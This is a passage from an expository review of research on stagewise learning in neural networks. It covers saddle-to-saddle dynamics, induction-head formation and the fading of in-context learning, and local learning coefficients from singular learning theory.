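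Deeper networks are also harder to analyse. Zhang and colleagues saw stages in simulations of them, but their analysis covers only two layers, as does that of Kunin and colleagues. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved that, when the initial weights are small, the fastest way out of the first saddle is close to a single pattern in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the strongest direction of the weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, so at least twice as strong in layer 16. The result covers only the first escape. Real loss curves often show no visible steps, though a smooth total loss can hide many small ones.

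The stages also depend on the training rule. Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all directions in the update have about the same strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon on linear networks. Under this version, all patterns grow at the same speed, and the time to finish learning one is proportional to √s. In the example above, the network would finish learning the difference between A and B before it finished learning what they share. Training is faster because it avoids the saddles, but the network no longer learns simple patterns before complex ones.

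### Simple statistics first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that deep networks first learn an essentially linear classifier. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt asked instead which statistics of the data a network uses. For images, the simplest statistics are the means, which give the average brightness of each pixel in each class. Covariances are the next simplest and describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels.

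They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then trained it again from the same initial weights on artificial copies of the dataset. The crudest copy had the right mean and covariance for each class but was otherwise random, so its images looked nothing like animals or vehicles. Yet for about the first 50 steps, the network trained on this copy did as well on real test images as the one trained on real images. With a copy that captured some higher-order statistics, the two networks matched for about 1,000 steps, and with a more realistic copy, for about 2,000. The same order appeared in a vision transformer, and in a ResNet-18 that had already trained on ImageNet and so didn't start from small random weights.

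A network can use more complex statistics of its data without learning a more complex function. Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single neuron that separated two classes with a straight line throughout training. The line's angle depended first on the class means, then on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics as well.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) did the reverse experiment, training networks on real pictures and testing the checkpoints on altered ones. For example, they edited pictures from one class so that their means and covariances matched those of another. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of these pictures to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Later in training, the edits had much less effect. This is more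 direct evidence that simple statistics drive a network's early classifications, because changing those statistics changed the classifications.

Belrose and colleagues suggest a reason why networks learn lower-order statistics first. They write the loss as a sum of contributions from statistics of each order, with factors of 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on. Higher-order statistics should therefore matter little until training has made the network sensitive to them. This is an intuition rather than a proof, and it is separate from the saddle-to-saddle account.

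### From single words to longer sequences

In text, the corresponding statistics are n-gram frequencies, or how often each sequence of n tokens occurs. For the word after "the cat sat on the", a unigram prediction ignores the context and favours common words, a bigram prediction uses only the last "the", and a trigram prediction uses "on the". Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies correspond exactly to the order-n statistics of the vectors that represent the text.

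They generated nonsense text that matched real text only in its unigram or bigram frequencies, then measured the loss of Pythia models on it. Pythia is a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, which EleutherAI released with their training checkpoints. Loss reached its low point first on the unigram text and then on the bigram text, both between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models learned more complex patterns. In larger models, they later fell again. By then these models had developed in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt to improve predictions without changing the weights, so they could pick up the unusual statistics of the nonsense text as they processed it. The random seed had very little effect on these curves.

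*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) followed the order further, in 1,418 checkpoints of many models. It compared the probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences with n-gram probabilities from the training text. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell.

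The order was the same in transformers and in two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without ordinary attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained all three on the same text, with six seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. The order therefore seems to come mainly from the text and the task of predicting it. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

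This doesn't mean that the models were little more than n-gram tables, since any good predictor of English will correlate with n-gram frequencies. N-grams of different orders also overlap, because the logarithm of a bigram probability is the logarithm of the word's overall frequency plus a term for what the previous word adds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports attempts to recover these quantities from the activations of two finished models. Overall frequency was the easiest to recover, and the added term was much harder than the full bigram probability. A model can therefore appear to represent bigrams well partly because it represents word frequency.

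Models that learn short sequences first also don't necessarily build grammar from the smallest pieces up. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial language with nested word categories. Early in training, the models treated all the words in a broad category alike, and so predicted sequences they had never seen. They learned the finer distinctions later. This fits the linear example, in which the network learned what A and B share before learning to tell them apart.

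### Does learning simple patterns first help a network generalise?

It can help when several solutions fit the training data equally well. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input formats into seven output formats, showing it only 14 of the 49 format combinations. With SGD, the network also gave the right answers for the 35 combinations it had never seen, because it had learned one shared representation. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the others. The SGD network's hidden layer used about four directions, as many as the task needs, while the Muon network's used far more.

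But the order in which a network learns patterns doesn't by itself determine where training ends. Given enough time, a wide linear network learns every pattern in its training data, including weak ones that occur by chance. Stopping training early will leave out these accidental patterns if they are weaker than the real ones.

Grokking, where memorisation comes first, is not clearly a counterexample, because some networks that grok start with weights too large for the linear theory to apply. Their general solution is simple in that it needs smaller weights, but it is not quick to learn. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* leaves open which measure of complexity, if any, would imply good generalisation.

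The simple pattern can also be the wrong one to rely on. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but scrambling the complex ones did not lower it. The networks had used only the simple feature, so they would fail wherever it stopped being reliable.

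How much a network relies on a misleading feature depends on how strong that feature is in the data. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, whose position gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD learned to recognise the digits better than those trained with Muon. When the pixel was brighter, the SGD networks relied mainly on it, and Muon worked better.

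## Induction heads: how they form and what replaces them

Language models first learn n-gram frequencies from the training text as a whole. These don't help them predict a name that a novelist has invented, even if it has already appeared ten times in the chapter. An induction head lets a model use the text in its context, by continuing a sequence the way it continued earlier. Induction heads form in ordinary language models and in small networks trained for study, so researchers can compare the process in both.

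### A circuit of two heads

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and must predict the next one. C followed B last time, so C is a sensible guess. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers make this prediction. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies a record of the preceding token into each position. In the later layer, the induction head attends to the position whose record matches the current token, B. That is the third position, which holds C, and the head copies C from there, raising its logit.

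| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Matches the current token, B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 | B | A | no |

An attention head finds matches by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and it attends most where the two agree. Here the query represents the current token, and each key represents the token before its position, as recorded by the first head. Without those records, the second head could find the earlier B but not the token after it. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form this circuit because the second head needs the first head's output as input.

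The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens and then repeating it. Because the model can't have memorised the sequence, it has to use the prompt to predict the repeat. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

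### In-context learning appears at the same time

If a model makes good use of its prompt, it should predict late tokens better than early ones. The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500 gives a score of −0.4, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

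Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. In ordinary transformers with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed about the same. (For the small models, they also put the window at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.) Induction heads formed in the same window. The total loss fell faster for a while, making a visible bump in the curve, which few single abilities cause.

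The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys" where the name had already appeared a few times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Ordinary one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning. But they differ from deeper models in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues made a small change that allows a single layer to do the job. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

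new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. When s is small, the key at C mostly represents B, so the head no longer needs another head to record the previous token. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

### Strong evidence in small models, weaker in large ones

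Ablation provides the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning that the score measures. Removing the heads also greatly reduced it in small models with MLPs, but the heads' share is harder to determine there because heads and MLPs can work together. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-size models.

The evidence for large models is mostly that the changes happen together, and their timing is known only roughly. Olsson and colleagues had about 15 checkpoints of each full-size model, each saved after twice as many steps as the last. Most of these models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, with only one inside the main window, so two changes could be well over a billion tokens apart and still look simultaneous.

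Something else might cause both changes. For instance, models might first learn to combine layers in this window, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms that use the prompt possible. This can't explain the one-layer smeared-key models, which have no layers to combine, but it remains possible in large models.

Some heads in the 13-billion-weight model do more than copy. One met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also matched words in an English sentence with their French and German translations. Induction heads therefore plausibly account for more in-context learning than literal repetition alone, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much more.

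The similar timing across models is also weak evidence that the path is fixed, because each model was trained only once and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Some parts of the circuit are useless without the others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects the training of a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. Labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them from other sequences did not help.

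The network soon reached 50% accuracy by learning to choose between the two labels in the prompt, and it stayed at that level for a long time. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The network also handled characters it had never seen.

A simple model explains the delay. Let a, b and c be the strengths of three parts of a circuit that works only as well as their product, abc. If the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

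da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

This is the linear network's saddle point with one more factor, so the start is slower still. Suppose every part that still has to be learned starts at 0.1 and the others are fixed at 1:

| Parts still to learn | Time until abc = 0.1 | Time until abc = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 2.2 |
| Two | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Three | 8.0 | 10.0 |

When there is only one part to learn, the loss falls from the start, but with three, four-fifths of the time passes before the product reaches a tenth of its target.

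Singh and colleagues used clamping to test whether real induction heads form in this way. Throughout training, they held chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learned normally. Clamping changes the course of training, so it gives better evidence about causes than a progress measure applied to saved checkpoints. They left only one head active in the second layer to keep the comparison simple.

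| What they held fixed | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | flat stretch, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | much the same |
| All of the first layer's part | flat stretch, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | short flat stretch, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer's part and copying | close to a smooth exponential fall |
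| The first layer's part and matching | smooth exponential fall |

They conclude that three parts have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the result to the output. Earlier accounts had mostly assumed that copying was easy. Changes to the data supported treating matching and copying as separate parts, since adding more kinds of character lengthened the time needed to learn only matching, and adding more labels did so only for copying.

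The same study shows that ablating heads one at a time can mislead. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy alone, yet removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others compensated. Removing any other head had almost no effect, so someone who tested the heads individually could easily have concluded that those seven did nothing. But the additional heads sped up learning, since networks with only one second-layer head still learned the task but took longer.

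### A simpler solution can delay the circuit

On other tasks, the network can do fairly well without the full circuit. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where each token's probabilities depend only on the previous token. Each sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

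Take the sequence a b a b a c a b a. The letter a is the most common, with five places out of nine, so simple counting suggests another a. But the four earlier a's led to b three times and to c once. If every possible set of probabilities is equally likely in advance, the best estimate that j will follow i is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is the number of times anything has followed i, and k is the number of different tokens. This gives b a probability of 4/7, or 57%, and another a only 1/7. The trained networks came close to these estimates. In each, the second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one.

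The networks reached this solution in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability, then used the overall frequencies in the prompt, and after a long plateau switched rapidly to the pair frequencies. There was one more stage when the right answer depended on the previous two tokens. The order resembles the one in Pythia, though these networks computed the frequencies from the prompt rather than storing those of their training data.

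Learning the simpler intermediate solution first seems to have delayed the better one. Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on chains in which overall frequencies were no help. These networks learned the pair frequencies much sooner, with no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

To explain the delay, they analysed a simplified two-layer model. At the start, the gradient pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but it pushes the first layer towards the current token rather than the previous one, which leads towards counting overall frequencies. The first layer's gradient favours the previous token only after the second layer has begun to match tokens. On the chains where frequencies don't help, the early push towards the current token is much weaker.

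The evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in real transformers. But the analysis also predicts that the first layer will for a time favour looking back any odd number of tokens, even though only looking back one token helps. Edelman and colleagues found this unexpected pattern in their transformers shortly before the circuit formed, which suggests that the simplified model has some bearing on the real one.

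*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the study assumed unlimited training data. Memorising particular chains was therefore never a competing solution.

### Which training text builds induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training text that produces induction heads in ordinary language models. They used an influence function, which estimates how a training example affects some property of the network without retraining it. For a text z, the estimate is

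influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here L(z) is the loss on the text, and f measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's own weights only. H describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse gives more importance to directions where the loss curves gently. Roughly, a text has high influence if learning to predict it would also make the head better at copying.

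For the smallest Pythia model, researchers scored about a million training sequences from the period when the head was forming. Many of the highest-scoring sequences were extremely repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, program code, database records and the same few letters repeated. Someone cleaning the dataset might well have removed some of them.

Chen and colleagues then retrained four Pythia models, with up to 160 million weights, to see whether this text had the predicted effect. Induction heads formed later or more weakly when they ignored the most influential sequences, at most 10% of the total, and sooner when they duplicated them. Doing the same with random sequences had little effect. As another control, they added text that matched the influential sequences in its repeated word pairs and triples, among other properties. This had a smaller effect than adding copies of the influential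 sequences themselves, so the method seems to pick out something beyond simple repetition.

The changes affected how fast the heads formed more than how strong they became, since they eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential text. Influential sequences were spread evenly through training, and those from other periods also helped, so no sudden change in the data triggered the heads. They kept developing even when 95% of the sequences did not contribute to training during part of the window. This fits the clamping results, in which a steady signal produces a sudden change because the parts depend on each other.

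In the smallest model, the heads formed between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. Pythia models train on roughly two million tokens per step, so this was 2.5 to 4.2 billion tokens into training, much as in Olsson and colleagues' models. In the 160-million-weight model, the heads formed earlier, within the first 800 steps, or 1.7 billion tokens.

Chen and colleagues also tested artificial text. They had a language model describe the patterns in the influential sequences and write programs to generate more text with those patterns. By the end of the test period, adding this text had raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16%. Patterns from the smallest model helped the largest model more than its own patterns did.

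The in-context learning score improved when the added data strengthened the heads and got worse when deletions weakened them. This supports a causal link in models trained on ordinary text, but only indirectly, because the experiments changed the data and not the heads themselves. Repetitive text might also teach a model to use its prompt in other ways, and Chen and colleagues accept that there could be a hidden common cause. Their largest retrained model was also about eighty times smaller than Olsson and colleagues' largest.

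### In-context learning can fade

After the transition, Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score stayed roughly constant. But in a more artificial setting, in-context learning can disappear again. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues gave 12-layer transformers eight labelled drawings of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. This time, each character kept its label throughout training, so a network could either find the label in the prompt or recall it from training, which the researchers call in-weights learning.

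To find out which method a network was using, researchers tested it on prompts that labelled the characters 0 or 1 at random, so remembered labels were no help. Accuracy on these prompts peaked and then declined over tens of millions of steps. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the decline. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak.

In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks, but making the networks deeper had no consistent effect. It also faded more slowly when there were more kinds of character, and when their distribution was moderately uneven, with some characters much more common than others. When the distribution was very uneven, in-context learning never appeared.

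Singh and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights, unless it was too strong, prevented the fading for as long as they trained. This suggests that using the prompt requires smaller weights than remembering the labels. Without the penalty, the network moves from the more general solution to the less general one, which is a kind of grokking in reverse. Penalising only the MLPs or the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not, as one would expect if the network stored the remembered labels mainly outside the attention layers.

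The experiments did not include large language models. Natural text contains many different words with very uneven frequencies, both of which should delay fading, and many developers use weight decay. The experiments show that in-context learning can fade even when it solves the training task, but they do not show that fading is likely in a deployed model.

### Rival strategies that share a layer

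In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied why in-context learning appears at all if the network eventually switches to another strategy. They reproduced the fading of in-context learning in two-layer transformers without MLPs, using 12,800 kinds of character and only two labelled drawings in each prompt.

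The strategy that took over in these networks was a hybrid of remembering and copying, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning. The networks did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt. When it was there but attached to the wrong character, they chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. They had learned which label belonged to which character, but used this knowledge only to choose between the labels in the prompt.

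Both strategies use the second layer to attend to a label and copy it, but they use the first layer differently. During in-context learning, first-layer heads connect each label with the drawing before it, while under the hybrid strategy they attend to the label itself. To check this, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the whole run and replaced each one's second layer with the one from the end of training. After the initial flat stretch, in-context learning still rose and fell almost as before. When they instead froze the first layer at some point, the behaviour stopped changing. The second-layer induction heads therefore remain after in-context learning fades, but as part of a different circuit.

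The shared layer also helps in-context learning to appear. When the labels changed in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, networks got stuck on a long plateau. They learned quickly if they were given the second layer of a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy. Their second layers still helped, but only if taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Later ones had probably become too specialised.

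The strategies also compete. Once a network had fully learned the hybrid strategy, it never developed in-context learning when trained further on data where both strategies work. In-context learning appears first in an ordinary run because it is quicker to learn, and it uses a second layer that learning the slower hybrid strategy helps to build.

Singh and colleagues put these ideas into a small mathematical model with the loss

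(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × (overlap)

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy, and the last term penalises having both first-layer mechanisms at once. The two strategies share the factors that represent the second layer. If μ is above zero, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to zero, so in-context learning appears and then fades. If μ is zero, in-context learning reaches zero loss first and stays.

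This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning. In the original data, the prompt's example of a character was usually a different drawing from the one to be labelled, which made exact matching harder. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted. The same change appeared to work in 12-layer transformers, although in-context learning faded so slowly there that even networks trained on the original data had not lost it completely by the end of training.

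### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Individual heads also change function in language models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. For instance, if the examples pair English words with their opposites, the output represents the task of giving the opposite.

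Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads started with high induction scores. They appeared at about the same time as the heads that remained induction heads and were at first about as good at induction. Their induction scores then gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

Induction may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism, but tracking the scores can't show that it is necessary. A better test would be to prevent these heads from performing induction early in training and check whether they still become function-vector heads.

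The change makes the in-context learning score harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues caution that the mechanism behind in-context learning may change even if the score stays constant. Predictions at token 50 keep improving after the transition, so predictions at token 500 must also improve to maintain the gap that the score measures. Induction heads could therefore provide most in-context learning when it first appears and a smaller share by the end of training, with no change in the score.

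## Small transformers: measuring stages by the geometry of the loss

A score designed for induction heads detects only induction heads. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, suggests a measure that depends only on how the loss changes when the weights move slightly, so researchers can use it without guessing which mechanism the model will learn.

### Counting the constrained directions

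Many settings of the weights compute the same function. In a linear network, for instance, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged. The weights of a trained network can therefore usually move in many directions with little or no effect on the loss.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how much of this freedom a solution has. Take all the weight settings near the solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's own, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. For small ε, leaving out a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

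V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so the volume shrinks slowly when λ is low. With a single weight w and the solution at w = 0, the volume is just the width of an interval:

| Loss near w = 0 | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.005 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.020 | 0.014 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1/4 |
| 0 (the weight has no effect) | unlimited | unlimited | 0 |

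If several weights affect the loss separately, their contributions to λ add, so λ = d/2 when the data firmly fix all d weights. If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum of the two weights matters, and λ is 1/2 rather than 1. So λ is roughly half the number of directions the data constrain, with weakly constrained directions counting for less. It doesn't depend on steepness, since w² and 100w² have the same λ.

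### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from a checkpoint and repeatedly move the weights a little way down the gradient, add random noise, and pull them back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If the loss is w² and the pull is weak, the sampler visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), and the estimate comes out at 1/2, as it should. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

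*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method throughout the training of two small transformers. The estimates for a language model with only 3 million weights took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Strictly speaking, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at one during training. The estimates were still stable when the pull was strong enough, and the researchers list the reason for this as an open question.

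### A trade between fit and complexity

In Bayesian inference, one starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights, then raises the probability of those that fit the data well. The result is the posterior. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average loss on n training examples, and log is the natural logarithm. F is called the free energy, a name from physics, and the posterior probability is highest for the region where F is lowest. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. The first term grows much faster than the second as n increases.

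Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.30 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.25 and λ = 60:

| Examples, n | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 664 | simple |
| 5,000 | 1,585 | 1,761 | simple |
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 3,053 | complex |
| 20,000 | 6,099 | 5,594 | complex |

The two are equal when 0.05n = 50 log n, at about 9,100 examples. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. Over the 200 examples centred on the crossing, the odds go from about 85 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to about 85 to 1 against it. The exact crossing point is less certain, because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If these added 10 to one solution's F, the crossing would move by over 200 examples.

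When two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is favoured. This resembles Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, but they measure simplicity by the size of the weights a circuit needs.

### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues studied a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and a second network, with about 50,000 weights, that learned in-context linear regression. Each regression prompt contained pairs (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. The weighting changed from prompt to prompt, so the network had to infer it from the pairs.

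They plotted λ against the logarithm of the training step, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in each network that coincided with the stages between these boundaries:

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 (language) | 0–900 | predictions approached bigram frequencies |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | the model began to use token positions and learned common longer sequences |
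| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | nothing significant found |
| LR1 (regression) | 0–1,000 | the network learned the best answer that ignores the examples, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | it learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | it got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights fell to zero |
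| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | both trends continued, and the loss of normalisation weights spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | from 320,000 | nothing significant found |

LM3 and LM4 have the best independent support, because Olsson and colleagues had already identified the induction circuit by other means. The evidence for LM1 and LM2 is mostly about behaviour, apart from one ablation in which removing the model's information about token positions made almost no difference during LM1 but raised the loss from LM2 onwards. Hoogland and colleagues also found that the parts that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during LM2, before this was visible in the attention patterns or outputs.

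During LR3 and LR4, λ fell sharply. This may be partly because the network lost normalisation weights, so its output stopped depending on many of its other weights. The fall during LM3 is harder to explain. The free-energy formula allows λ to fall if the fit gets no worse, but in the usual example a model jumps to a better and more complex solution. Linear networks also learn progressively more complex functions. Neither example explains why a model should become simpler just as previous-token heads are forming.

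Researchers mostly interpreted the stages afterwards, which weakens the match. They used a fixed procedure to find the boundaries, but the positions depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the use of a logarithmic axis. They based the descriptions on scores for mechanisms they already knew about. If researchers try enough scores, they are likely to find one that changes during almost any long stretch of training. Hoogland and colleagues say that their method can detect a change without prior knowledge of the mechanism, but that someone still has to work out what changed.

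The curves contain information that simpler measures miss. In the regression network, measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries. When the runs were repeated with five seeds, the language model went through stages LM1 to LM4 every time, although LM5 split further in three runs. The regression network went through all five stages every time. The repeats were compared by their curves of loss and λ, so they are evidence for a common sequence of geometric changes but don't show that the runs formed identical circuits.

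### One attention head at a time

A single λ for the whole network can't show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates λ separately for each of the 16 heads in the same language model, by letting the sampler change one head's weights while all other weights stay fixed.

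The heads' curves were similar at first, then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified from attention patterns and ablations: previous-token, current-token, induction and "multigram" heads. Multigram heads memorise common combinations of tokens, which need not be next to each other. In the second layer, the heads with higher λ had memorised more of these combinations, while induction heads and a head that matches brackets had lower λ. We would expect this if λ measures the length of the description a head needs. Wang and colleagues don't trust the exact values, but think the estimates probably rank the heads correctly.

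They also measured λ on particular kinds of text. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on program code. If that head specialised in patterns common in code, removing it should harm the model's predictions on code most. Ablation supported this, since the worst-affected predictions often involved punctuation and special characters.

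Another prediction led to a circuit that nobody had described. To isolate simple multigrams, Wang and colleagues measured λ on text generated by a one-layer model, which can't learn the more complex ones. From LM3 onwards, λ fell for the first layer's multigram heads, although ablation showed that these heads still helped to predict multigrams. The researchers suspected that the heads were forgetting simple combinations and starting to supply information to the second layer.

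The researchers used the geometry to decide where to look, then tested their explanation with separate interventions, and the results on brackets supported it. At step 8,500, ablating one first-layer head affected a set of multigrams unrelated to brackets. By the end of training, ablating that head strongly affected how the model closed brackets, and so did ablating a particular second-layer head. When the researchers blocked the information passing from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head, the model got worse at closing nested brackets. The effect on brackets that weren't nested was small by the end of training.

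### SGD is not Bayesian sampling

Developmental interpretability uses singular learning theory to study networks as they train. Barez and colleagues list it as one of six research orientations in the field. As Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, researchers model training as an idealised Bayesian process, use the theory to predict what will happen, and test the predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way.

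But ordinary training is not Bayesian. A posterior assigns probability to every setting of the weights, and that probability can shift to a distant region as data accumulates. SGD moves a single setting in short steps, so it may never reach the region where the posterior probability is highest. The free-energy formula also compares minima, whereas the long plateaus of linear networks occur near saddle points. Gradient descent alone is enough to explain the sudden improvements between those plateaus.

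Lee and colleagues call this gap the main theoretical limitation of their framework. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis with some support, and cite Mingard and colleagues (2021) as evidence.

The volume hypothesis is a broader version of the larger-volume explanation of grokking. If general solutions fill far more of weight space than other solutions that fit the training data, almost any method of fitting that data will probably find a general one. Chiang and colleagues tested this by guessing weights at random until a network fitted its training set. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), guessed solutions generalised about as well as trained ones in experiments on small versions of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST.

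Such tests have to be small. If a random network had an even chance of getting each yes-or-no label right, fitting 10 labels would take about 1,000 guesses, and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰. Other evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* describes one set of experiments in which randomly sampled networks generalised poorly, and another, using a method from molecular physics to estimate volumes, that supported the hypothesis. The two sets had used training sets of different sizes, and in the paper's own experiments at sizes in between, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume may therefore explain much of generalisation when data is plentiful, with gradient descent contributing more when data is scarce.

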